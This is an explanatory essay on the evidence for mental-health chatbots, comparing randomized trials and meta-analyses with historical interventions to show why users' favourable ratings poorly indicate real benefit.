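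Watching an upsetting film is very different from going through a divorce, and comfort may be what a person needs most on the first night. Nils and Rimé themselves suggest that people may be ready to rethink an event only later. A chatbot can offer comfort or help someone rethink what happened, but a rating collected at the end of a comforting conversation would mostly reflect the person's relief.

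### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s a Boston physician, Richard Cabot, set up a programme to keep boys in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, out of trouble. Its staff paired 506 boys, whose average age was about ten, by similar background and temperament. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get help. For about five years, counsellors visited the chosen boys and their families, on average twice a month. They arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps, and tried to help with problems at home. The other boys received nothing from the programme.

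Joan McCord traced the men thirty years after the programme ended and reported her findings in *A Thirty-Year Follow-Up of Treatment Effects* (1978). About two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the programme had helped them, and some thought it had kept them from a life of crime.

But when McCord compared the treated men with the untreated men, she found no outcome on which the programme had clearly helped. Similar numbers in the two groups had criminal records, but the treated men were more likely to have committed more than one crime. They were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, tended to die younger, and had less prestigious jobs that they found less satisfying.

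Researchers disagree about how much harm the program did. McCord compared the groups on dozens of outcomes, and critics pointed out that some differences were bound to appear by chance. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) followed the boys into old age and found no significant difference in mortality between the groups (*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention*). But in *When Interventions Harm*, Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999) found that the damage was concentrated among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, and thought the boys had encouraged one another's bad behaviour there. If they were right, the harm was real, and few of the men would have suspected its cause.

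The lack of benefit is much less controversial than the harm, and it is enough to raise the question of why so many men thought they had been helped. A man who had stayed out of prison could remember a kind adult who had taken an interest in him, and it was natural to connect the two. But he had never met the boy the staff had paired him with for comparison, who had also stayed out of prison, so he was a poor judge of what would have happened without the visits. The men may still have been right that the visits were good for them at the time, since kindness matters to a ten-year-old even if it doesn't change his life.

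### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing became common in the 1980s and 1990s as a way to prevent lasting distress after accidents, disasters and attacks. Soon after the event, a counsellor asked people to describe what had happened and how they had felt, and explained which reactions to expect. Many people assumed this was better than leaving victims to cope alone.

*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reports a follow-up of a trial that randomly assigned 106 people in hospital after road accidents to either one debriefing session of about an hour or standard care. Debriefing showed no benefit after four months. Three years later, the debriefed patients were worse off, with more psychiatric symptoms, more pain, more anxiety as passengers, worse everyday functioning and more money problems. Among the patients most troubled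 by memories of the accident at the start, those who were debriefed remained distressed, while the others mostly recovered. Only a little over half of the original patients took part in the last follow-up, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

The best evidence on satisfaction comes from a much larger trial in an Australian maternity hospital. *Randomised Controlled Trial of Midwife Led Debriefing* (Small, Lumley and colleagues, 2000) studied 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum extraction. Half of them had the chance to talk through the birth with a midwife before going home, and 94% of these women said the session was helpful or very helpful. Six months later, 17% of the women offered a session had scores indicating depression, compared with 14% of those who had received standard care. That difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign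 that the sessions reduced depression.

This result lets us estimate how often people call something helpful when it did not work, which a survey of chatbot users cannot do. If debriefing made no difference to these women's depression, then 94% of them called it helpful anyway. Even if every woman would have praised a version that worked, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.94, or about 1.06. One woman's endorsement would then raise a 50% belief that debriefing worked to about 52%. This calculation is rough, because some women may have benefited and others been harmed even if the average effect was zero. The women were also not asked whether the session had prevented depression. Many may have meant that they were glad to have someone explain what had gone wrong during the birth, which they were best placed to judge.

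Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) pooled the trials of single-session debriefing in *Psychological Debriefing for Preventing Post Traumatic Stress Disorder*, a review published by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. They found no evidence that debriefing prevented post-traumatic stress disorder or reduced depression or anxiety, and they recommended ending compulsory debriefing. The evidence of harm came mainly from two trials, the trial of road accident patients and another of people with bad burns. In the burns trial, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder after 13 months, compared with 9% of the others, but the debriefed patients had more severe burns to begin with.

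Defenders of debriefing objected that the trials had tested the wrong thing. Jeffrey Mitchell, who developed the best-known form, designed it for groups of emergency workers who had been through an event together, as part of a larger programme of support. Most of the trials gave a single session to individual patients, some of whom were still in pain. The objection is fair when the trials are used against every kind of debriefing. *Group Critical Incident Stress Debriefing with Emergency Services Personnel* (Tuckey and Scott, 2014) later reported a small randomized trial with groups of volunteer firefighters. The debriefed firefighters drank less afterwards than one comparison group and reported a better quality of life than another, but debriefing had no significant effect on post-traumatic stress or general distress.

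### What these cases prove about AI

The boys' programme and trauma debriefing show that most recipients can sincerely value help that does not achieve its purpose, even when the helpers are skilled and well-meaning. These cases don't establish that the same thing is happening with chatbots. Both are famous partly because the result was surprising. Many treatments that work are also popular, and nobody has counted how often popular help turns out to be useless.

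Chatbots also differ from both programmes. The midwives offered debriefing to women who had not asked for it, whereas people usually open a chatbot because they want to talk, and can stop whenever they like. That might make chatbots more useful than debriefing, or at least less likely to force someone to relive a trauma too soon. But a person can also return to a chatbot every night for a year, so both good and bad effects would have far longer to build up than in a single hour in hospital.

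Some of the mechanisms are more likely to apply to chatbots than the cases are. Natural recovery and regression to the mean depend on when people look for help, not on who or what provides it, so they will affect chatbot users as much as anyone else. In the regression example, about 80% of people who signed up at a score of 16 would score lower a month later, whether they had spent the month talking to a chatbot, seeing a therapist or waiting for an appointment.

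## Trials that compare chatbots with a waiting list

A waiting list shows how much users would have improved without the chatbot. In the best-known trial of this kind, people with depression who spent eight weeks on the waiting list improved about half as much as those who had the chatbot. Other trials have also found a benefit on average, though usually a smaller one.

### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built on a language model and trained on mental health dialogues curated by experts. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They recruited 210 US adults online who had symptoms of major depression or generalized anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users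 daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal from the National Elf Service, reports that among people with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group after four weeks and by 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22. The standard deviation was about 6 points, so the differences of 3.5 and 3.7 points give an effect size of roughly 0.6. Heinz and colleagues report a larger effect size, between 0.85 and 0.90, from their statistical model. They found effect sizes of 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight for anxiety, and 0.82 and 0.63 for concerns about weight.

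The most quoted figure from this trial is a 51% fall in depression symptoms. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports it along with falls of 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare Therabot's users with themselves eight weeks earlier. If the users' 7.93-point fall in depression scores is 51%, they started at about 15.5. The people on the waiting list should have started at about the same level, because participants were assigned at random, so their fall of 4.22 points is about 27%. Compared with waiting, Therabot therefore lowered depression scores by about 24% of their starting level, less than half of the quoted figure.

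By week eight, about 69% of Therabot's users had improved by at least five points, a meaningful change, but so had about 45% of the people on the waiting list. These estimates assume that the changes follow a bell curve.

Participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and they filled in the questionnaires themselves. The trial's registration, reproduced in Syfrah (2023), lists only the outcome assessor as masked. This does little to prevent bias when participants rate themselves.

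The trial also included staff who read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. According to CTBH, the Dartmouth research centre where Therabot's senior researcher works, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Someone who confides in a general-purpose assistant at home has no such team checking its replies.

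Users rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot at 3.59 on average. The rating covers the bond they felt and how far they agreed with the chatbot on what to work on. The usual short form of the questionnaire runs from 1 to 5, and outpatients give human therapists similar ratings. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, told Dartmouth that the symptom results were also comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy". But the trial didn't assign anyone to a human therapist, so both comparisons are with people in other studies.

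Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, criticized the trial in a letter published by MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She objected that Therabot's developer had run the trial and that the control group did nothing. Talking about problems usually helps, she wrote, even if the listener is a friend or a pet. The developer's role is a reason to want an independent replication, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong. The choice of control group is a more serious problem, because comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't show whether its therapeutic techniques mattered. CTBH also calls for a trial with an active control.

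Users said they were very satisfied with Therabot, and their ratings matched the trial's outcomes. Researchers could tell this only by comparing users with the control group.

### Kai against group therapy and a waiting list

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 995 distressed university students in Israel were randomly assigned to 12 weeks with Kai, a conversational AI platform, to face-to-face group therapy, or to a waiting list. At the end, students using Kai had improved on the GAD-7 by 2.15 points more than those on the waiting list and 2.17 points more than those in group therapy. On the PHQ-9, they had improved by 1.99 points more than those on the waiting list, but not significantly more than those in group therapy. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the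 groups.

Kai's advantage over group therapy was almost identical to its advantage over waiting, which means that group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Kai would reduce anxiety more than an effective therapy would. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, which describes a trial of the same design, also reports poor results for group therapy. Of the students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, only 10.4% of those in group therapy had dropped below the cutoff by the end, compared with 56.5% of those using the AI.

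The comparison with the waiting list is more informative, though the students again rated their own symptoms. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes the improvements as modest and notes that about 35% of each group was missing at the follow-up three months later. HCPLive reports that Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, and EurekAlert! reports that the platform has a human support team on call day and night.

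### Alliance and improvement

Students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai also improved more. In the researchers' statistical model, an alliance rating one standard deviation higher went with symptoms about 0.58 standard deviations lower (path coefficient −0.58). If the alliance caused the improvement, users' feelings about a chatbot would be much better evidence of whether it helps them than the weak correlations among ieso's clients suggest.

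But the same students supplied both numbers, and improvement could have caused the higher alliance ratings. A student whose anxiety lifts after her exams may feel warmly towards whatever she has been talking to. Her good mood could also make her answers to both questionnaires more positive. Suppose Kai had no effect, a third of its users recovered on their own, and those who recovered rated the alliance at 4.5 while everyone else rated it at 3.5. Alliance ratings would then perfectly predict recovery.

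Randomization doesn't settle the matter, because Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned students to Kai, not to a strong or weak bond with it. Gratitude would be a less plausible explanation if alliance in the second week predicted how much students improved afterward, after accounting for their improvement up to then. Randomly varying the chatbot's warmth would be a better test.

### What the pooled trials find

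Four recent meta-analyses cover different but overlapping sets of trials. *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) included every kind of chatbot. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered generative chatbots, which compose their own replies. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared older, rule-based chatbots with newer ones based on large language models. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) included only CBT chatbots for adults who had at least mild symptoms.

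In the table, a positive effect size means that chatbot users ended with fewer symptoms than the control group.

| Review | Studies | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues, all chatbots | 39 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Zhang and colleagues, generative | 14 | 0.49 | 0.43 (not significant) |
| Du and colleagues, rule-based | 9 | 0.27 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Du and colleagues, language models | 6 | 0.41 (not significant) | 0.71 (not significant) |
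| Gong and colleagues, CBT | 29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

The reviews share some trials, so they don't independently confirm one another. For example, Sohn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both include the Therabot trial. The reviews show small to moderate reductions in depression, but their results for anxiety are less consistent. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an effect on anxiety of only 0.03 across eight studies, while the effect on depression was 0.40.

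The evidence is thinnest for chatbots built on language models, the technology people now use most. Only three of the studies that Du and colleagues found had tested a language model on depression, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.73 to 1.55. That range is too wide to show whether these chatbots work. Most of the trials in the largest review tested chatbots that choose from prepared replies.

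Even a precise average would not reveal how well a particular chatbot works. Zhang and colleagues' average effect across all symptoms was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59. Someone about to offer a new chatbot needs a prediction interval instead, which estimates where the true effect in a new, similar setting is likely to fall. It is calculated roughly as

average ± t × √(variance of true effects + standard error²)

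where the standard error measures uncertainty about the average, and t is a multiplier of about 2.1 here. Zhang and colleagues estimate the standard error at 0.14 and the variance of true effects at about 0.37. The confidence interval therefore extends 2.1 × 0.14, or about 0.29, on either side of the average. The prediction interval extends 2.1 × √(0.37 + 0.02), or about 1.31, and runs from about −1.0 to 1.6. Their published interval, −0.85 to 1.67, is about as wide but sits slightly higher. More trials would narrow the confidence interval, but they would not make the chatbots, users and control groups any more alike.

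If true effects follow a bell curve with this average and variance, about three in ten are below zero, meaning that chatbot users did worse than the control group. This doesn't mean that three in ten chatbots harm people, because some control groups received usual care or self-help material, which may have worked better, and differences in trial quality probably add to the spread. But because the effects vary this much, a good average for chatbots is poor evidence about any one of them.

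Gong and colleagues' prediction interval for depression also includes zero, ranging from −0.13 to 1.23. When they removed five outlying trials, it narrowed to 0.21 to 1.10, which they interpret as a sign of more consistent benefits. This is not very reassuring, because removing the trials that differ most from the rest usually makes the remaining results look more consistent.

### Control groups, bias and follow-up

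If comparing chatbots with a waiting list exaggerates their benefit, effects should be larger against waiting lists than against active controls. The reviews don't clearly show this. Gong and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.49 against passive controls, such as waiting lists, and 0.60 against active ones, while the effects on anxiety were 0.28 and 0.18. Neither difference was significant. Zhang and colleagues found effects about 0.20 larger against passive controls. Du and colleagues found that rule-based chatbots reduced depression by 0.29 against no intervention and 0.24 against self-help books. These differences could also easily be due to chance.

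So there is some evidence that the waiting list doesn't explain the whole benefit. The evidence isn't strong, because the reviewers compared separate trials with different chatbots and participants, and they counted usual care as an active control. Trials that randomly assign people to a chatbot or another activity test this more directly.

Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of their 39 trials at high risk of bias, most often because of how the trials measured outcomes. Zhang and colleagues rated none of theirs at low risk. But the weakest trials do not seem to be responsible for the benefit. In Gong and colleagues' review, the four trials at low risk of bias had the largest average effect on depression, 0.78, compared with 0.59 in the 13 at high risk. Four trials are too few to settle the question, and Gong and colleagues still rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Some trials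 may also be missing from the reviews, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that clearly favourable results were about 3.5 times as likely to reach theirs as other results.

The effect depended more on how ill the participants were. Sohn and colleagues found an effect on depression of 0.64 in clinical groups, 0.34 in people with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people recruited without regard to symptoms. They suggest that regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, but that seems unlikely, since the control groups would regress as well. People with few symptoms may have little room to improve, though many of them could still truthfully say they enjoyed talking to the chatbot.

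The benefits may also fade. In Gong and colleagues' review, the effect on depression was 0.55 at the end of treatment and 0.32 at follow-up, when the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. Only nine trials contributed to the later depression figure, so some of the drop may be because those trials differed from the others. Therabot's eight-week results can't show whether its benefits last after people stop using it, because users still had access to it.

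### Two possible sources of inflation

Telling people to wait may keep them unwell. Someone who expects treatment in two months might put off seeing a doctor or sorting out a problem at work, which someone who expects no treatment might do sooner. In *Waiting List May Be a Nocebo Condition in Psychotherapy Trials*, Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014) pooled 49 trials of CBT for depression, with 2,730 participants. The odds of improving enough to count as a response to treatment were 2.9 times as high for people assigned to no treatment as for people on a waiting list.

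For example, if 20% of people on a waiting list improve substantially, their odds are 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.9 gives odds of about 0.73, so about 42% would improve with no treatment. If 45% improved with a chatbot, it would beat the waiting list by 25 percentage points but no treatment by only 3. The true gap between no treatment and the waiting list may be much smaller, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 5.7, the method relied partly on indirect comparisons between trials, and Furukawa and colleagues had doubts about the quality of the evidence.

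Patients who know which group they are in may also exaggerate the benefit. *Bias Due to Lack of Patient Blinding in Clinical Trials* (Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2014) examined 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to either a blinded or an open comparison. When patients knew their treatment, they reported an effect 0.56 standard deviations larger on average. That difference is nearly twice the average effect of chatbots on depression in Sohn and colleagues' review.

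But ten of those trials tested acupuncture. In the other two, the exaggeration was only 0.17 and could have been due to chance. Miguel and colleagues found that patients' own ratings of psychotherapy show no larger effects than masked clinicians' ratings do, which is another reason to doubt that chatbot trials are off by half a standard deviation. Some of the 0.56 may also be real relief that patients felt because they expected it.

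Subtracting these figures from the chatbots' results would be wrong, because the two kinds of inflation may overlap and both estimates come from other treatments. But the figures do show that the design of the trials could account for much, and perhaps all, of an effect of 0.3 against a waiting list.

### What waiting-list trials establish

These trials provide good evidence that distressed volunteers who are offered certain chatbots report less depression some weeks later than volunteers who are told to wait. Natural recovery and regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because both groups were equally subject to them. But Kuta et al. (2026) found no significant differences in depression or anxiety between their AI therapy group and the comparison groups, and think a larger, longer trial may be needed.

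Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can't show why the chatbot group did better. The chatbot's advice may have helped, but so may hope, daily reminders or putting worries into words. Someone facing a long wait for psychological therapy may not care why she feels better, and National Elf Service mentions a mental health trust in England where people wait more than a year. The reason matters more to someone choosing between a chatbot and a workbook, or deciding whether to pay for one.

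The trials are much less informative about harm. Of the 39 that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on adverse events, and most trials of this size would not detect a rare harm even with monitoring for it.

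## Trials that compare chatbots with another activity

In the largest trial of this kind, people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot were no better off a few weeks later than people who talked to it about a hobby. Both groups gave its advice similar ratings. A survey of only the first group would have made the advice look successful.

### What an active control removes

In the invented trial described earlier, average PHQ-9 scores fell from 15 to 9 in the chatbot group and from 15 to 12 in the control group. Suppose the researchers add a third group, who spend the same amount of time on a workbook, and their average falls to 10. The six-point fall in the chatbot group then splits into

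6 = 3 + 2 + 1.

Three of the six points would have come without help. Two more came from things the workbook also offers, such as time set aside, the novelty of a new activity, hope that it will work, and regular questions about how one feels. Only the last point came from something the chatbot has and the workbook lacks. With a standard deviation of 6, the chatbot's effect size is 0.5 against no help and 0.17 against the workbook.

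An active control doesn't rule out every other explanation. Someone who signed up to try an AI therapist may be disappointed to get a workbook, so the comparison is fair only if both activities seem equally promising to participants.

The result also depends on what the control contains. If a lonely man mainly needs company, a chat about football may help him as much as a chat about his loneliness, and a trial comparing the two will show no difference. A chatbot that does no better than the control can therefore still be useful. If the chatbot and the workbook had both brought scores down to 10, both scores would still have been two points lower than with no help.

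Smaller differences also need much larger trials. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect size d, a trial needs roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. That is 64 per group for an effect of 0.5, but nearly 600 for an effect of 0.17. Many chatbot trials are too small to show that a chatbot beats a decent alternative, even if it does.

For judging users' reports, an active control has a further advantage. It shows how often people say "it helped" about something else.

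### Personal problems against hobbies

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) collected those answers for *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population.

Participants filled in questionnaires about mood, sleep, health and social life. They then chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it, such as whether they often felt lonely or had stalled at work. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which was one of the most widely used models at the time. In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem, and the researchers varied whether the model was instructed to stress safety, suggest concrete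 steps, or use personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest.

The control group talked to the same model for the same length of time, and both groups had already answered the same questions about their problems. The groups differed only in the subject of the conversation and the model's instructions. When people talked about hobbies, the model still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so both groups received advice.

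Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The answers, on a five-point scale, did not differ detectably between the groups. People who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher than people who hadn't, both for personal advice (1.00) and for hobby advice (0.98).

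Luettgau and colleagues combined the well-being questionnaires into a single score, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly worse than the hobby group, relative to where they had started (−0.09). At the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Any lasting average advantage from discussing problems is therefore unlikely to be much above 0.04, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

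The hobby conversation improved people's well-being for a while, but by the follow-up both groups were roughly back where they had started. People who discussed a problem felt a little worse afterward, without the later improvement that sometimes makes this worthwhile in therapy.

### What the hobby group reveals about ratings

If the researchers had studied only the people who discussed a problem, many readers would have taken the results as good evidence that the advice worked. Three-quarters of these people had acted on the advice. They were more likely than those who ignored it to say it made them feel better, and their well-being, measured by questionnaire, had improved by 0.11 more.

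The hobby group showed the same pattern, and the extra improvement among those who followed the advice was, if anything, larger (0.17). Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow suggestions and feel better, whatever the suggestions are about. Luettgau and colleagues also mention that some participants may have reported following the advice and feeling better because they thought the researchers expected it.

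Users seem to have been about as likely to give a favourable rating after a chat about a hobby as after advice on a personal problem. A favourable rating is therefore almost no evidence of whether the personal advice had any special value.

Both groups' ratings may have been accurate. People rated only the advice they had followed, and someone who took up a suggestion about photography may have felt better for it. This can't be ruled out, because the trial had no group without a conversation. But any such benefit was too small or too brief to raise either group's average well-being noticeably by the follow-up. Even if every rating was accurate, a company could not use the ratings to show that its chatbot is good at helping with problems.

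The ratings were still somewhat informative. Neither ratings nor well-being differed between the problem and hobby groups, so comparing the groups' ratings would have correctly suggested no difference in well-being. Ratings also reflected a small difference between versions of the chatbot. When the model had personal information about participants, those who followed its advice rated it slightly higher, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher than without that information, though still no higher than in the hobby group.

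The share of people who followed the chatbot's advice was a worse measure of benefit, because it was 16 percentage points higher for personal advice with no corresponding gain in well-being.

### Deterioration in both groups

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for people who got worse, using two-question versions of the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. In every condition, about 6% to 8% of participants crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety, or worsened by at least two points.

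Some people's mood worsens in any three-week period, and a single conversation about a hobby such as gardening is unlikely to be the cause. Without the hobby group, a critic could have reported that about one person in fourteen deteriorated after taking advice from AI, which would have been as misleading as crediting the chatbot with everyone who improved.

The trial is weaker evidence that personal advice caused no harm at all. The hobby group had only about 256 people, so a rate of 7% is about 18 people. The trial could easily have missed an increase of two or three percentage points in the other group.

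The replies were also safer than those an ordinary user would get, because a second AI model checked each one and had GPT-4o replace any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these.

### How far the result extends

The trial tested a single 20-minute conversation, so its result may not hold for people who talk to a chatbot every night for months. The participants were paid members of the public, not patients, and many had no serious problem. People who turn to a chatbot when they are upset might gain more than people who discuss a problem because researchers asked them to.

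The trial also used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has since been replaced by much more capable models. A newer model's advice might help users more than a chat about hobbies does.

### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Trials can compare a therapy chatbot with a chat about hobbies to test whether discussing problems matters, or with a general-purpose chatbot to test whether the therapy matters.

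In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) recruited 185 adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment, and analysed data from 147 of them. One group used ChatMind, a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards a goal. A second group used ordinary ChatGPT and was told to treat it as a therapy chatbot and talk to it about whatever was bothering them. Both groups were supposed to have three conversations a week for three weeks. A third group only completed the questionnaires.

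Scores on the PHQ-9, a depression scale, improved by 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with questionnaires alone (effect size 0.47), and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (effect size 0.44). Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure.

If both chatbots do reduce depression, the therapeutic method may add little to what ChatGPT already offers. But the trial was too small to show that they work equally well. The confidence interval for the difference in PHQ-9 scores ran from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. A difference at either end of that range would be nearly as large as the whole benefit over questionnaires alone.

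That benefit is uncertain. Only 92 of the 147 participants completed the final survey, and people who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay. The ChatMind result was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046), and the test was one-sided, which means it counted only differences in the expected direction. The researchers did not correct the ChatGPT result, which they had not planned to test. Because everyone was promised ChatMind after the three weeks, the questionnaire group was in effect a waiting-list group.

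Kuta and colleagues measured attitudes to AI before the trial but don't report how satisfied people were afterwards. Completion rates are only a rough substitute. About 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all their conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group. But ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format, so the difference may reflect convenience more than how helpful people found each chatbot.

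### The same course with and without AI

The trial with the most closely matched treatment and control groups tested an online CBT course in Japan. In *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, So, Sekizawa and colleagues randomly assigned 1,187 adults to the course with AI feedback, the same course without it, or a waiting list. Both versions had six weekly sessions with a 15-minute video and an exercise in examining negative thoughts.

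In the AI version, an animated character offered sympathy and suggestions in response to what people wrote, and its expression changed to match. In the other version, it kept a neutral face and gave stock replies such as "Uh-huh". The researchers told both groups only that the course used "the latest technology", so people didn't know whether they had the AI version, which is rare in chatbot trials.

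After seven weeks, people who took either version gave it an average satisfaction score of about 21 on a scale from 8 to 32. Average PHQ-9 scores had started just under 9 in every group. At seven weeks they were 7.90 with AI, 7.75 without it and 8.28 on the waiting list, and three months later they were 7.37, 7.17 and 7.86. None of the differences between groups was significant.

Here too, the two versions compared the same way on ratings as on symptoms. The satisfaction score alone would have been less informative, because people were moderately satisfied with a course that had no detectable effect on depression compared with waiting. The course may still have had a small effect. At three months, the confidence interval for the AI version included a benefit of up to 1.1 points over the waiting list, and most participants had only mild symptoms at the start.

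AI feedback did keep more people doing the exercises. By the sixth week, a little over 40% of the AI group were still doing them, compared with about 30% of the other group. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* reports a similar result from a trial in which a generative CBT tool increased engagement compared with digital workbooks but did not significantly improve symptoms overall.

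A separate analysis by So and colleagues looked at people who had at least mild symptoms and had completed three or more sessions. The version without AI did better than the waiting list after seven weeks, and the AI version had fewer people above the depression cutoff three months later. Neither result is strong evidence, because the analysis kept only the more persistent people in the course groups but everyone with symptoms on the waiting list, so the groups were no longer comparable.

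The trial also tested old technology. Its ethics approval number suggests that it dates from about 2015, and the program drew on a collection of earlier users' entries rather than holding an open conversation. The results are therefore a poor guide to what a current chatbot could add to the same course.

### Lumen and a human coach

Lumen is a voice-based coach that teaches people to break problems down and choose practical solutions. *Effects of a virtual voice-based coach delivering problem-solving treatment on emotional distress* reports a pilot trial in adults with mild to moderate depression or anxiety, of whom 42 used Lumen and 21 were on a waiting list. Lumen's users improved more, with effect sizes of 0.49 for depression and 0.51 for anxiety, but the pilot had no active control.

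Veeva's *Study of a PST Trained Voice Enabled Artificial Intelligence Counselor* describes a planned larger trial that would assign about 100 people to Lumen, 50 to a human coach who teaches the same method, and 50 to a waiting list, and assess them after 18 weeks. This design can show how Lumen compares with both a person and no treatment. If Lumen and the human coach produced similar results, comparing them with the waiting list would help show whether both had worked or neither had.

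With groups of 100 and 50, however, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Lumen and the coach only if the effect size is about 0.5 or more. It could therefore miss a smaller but still important advantage for the human coach.

*Association Between User Interaction and Treatment Response of a Voice-Based Coach* reports that users in the pilot rated their experience and their alliance with Lumen at each session. If people in the larger trial rate Lumen and the human coach on the same scales, the researchers could also check whether the higher-rated coach helps people more.

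### A breakup chatbot with good ratings and good results

Ratings and outcomes both favoured the chatbot in a trial of *overit*, an app for people who have been through a breakup. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and United Kingdom to either one conversation of about 20 minutes with the chatbot or questionnaires alone. The chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked about the breakup, looked for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", and helped the person question it and consider other explanations.

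Afterwards, chatbot users gave an average of 7.92 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, while the control group gave their app 5.80. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.23 points in the chatbot group and 3.68 in the control group, on a scale from 16 to 64. The effect size was 0.70.

After about a month, the chatbot group's distress was still 9.84 points below its starting level, but the control group had by then improved by 7.26 points, and the effect size had fallen to 0.26. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up recovery without changing the eventual outcome.

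The control group had improved 40% as much as the chatbot group after a week and 74% as much after a month. A user who credits the chatbot with her whole recovery would therefore overestimate its effect more after a month than after a week, although she would have recovered slightly more by then.

### How much the control group explains

The control group rated "the app", which had only given them questionnaires, while the other group rated "the chatbot". Most people would probably recommend a responsive conversation over a set of questions about their ex, whether or not the conversation helped them recover. The difference of about two points between the groups' ratings is therefore weak evidence that people could tell the chatbot was working.

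The control group's app only asked them questions, but they rated it 4.78 out of 7 for empathy and support, and 19.3% of them reported a sudden insight. These figures give some idea of how favourably people rate an app that offers no conversation. The chatbot scored 6.26 for empathy, and 61.7% of its users reported an insight.

The difference in distress could also have several causes. Talking about the breakup, attention from something that seemed sympathetic, and the expectation of feeling better may all have helped. People who hoped for a chatbot and got questionnaires may have been disappointed. The chatbot group also saw their distress presented as a "breakup recovery score", which could have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues point out that distress did not rebound a month later, when the survey no longer showed a score, so the score is unlikely to explain the whole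 effect.

About a third of participants did not complete the one-week questionnaire, and the researchers had designed the chatbot themselves. They acknowledge that small trials with inactive controls tend to exaggerate effects. They compare their result with a review of other single-session treatments, which found an average effect of only 0.25.

There are still reasons to think the method contributed. The chatbot challenged people's beliefs, which some found uncomfortable, so it was not just telling them what they wanted to hear. People who reported an insight straight after the session had a larger fall in distress a week later, even after accounting for which group they were in, which suggests that some immediate self-reports help predict later improvement. But insights were not randomly assigned, and people who were already starting to recover may have found it easier to see their breakup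 differently.

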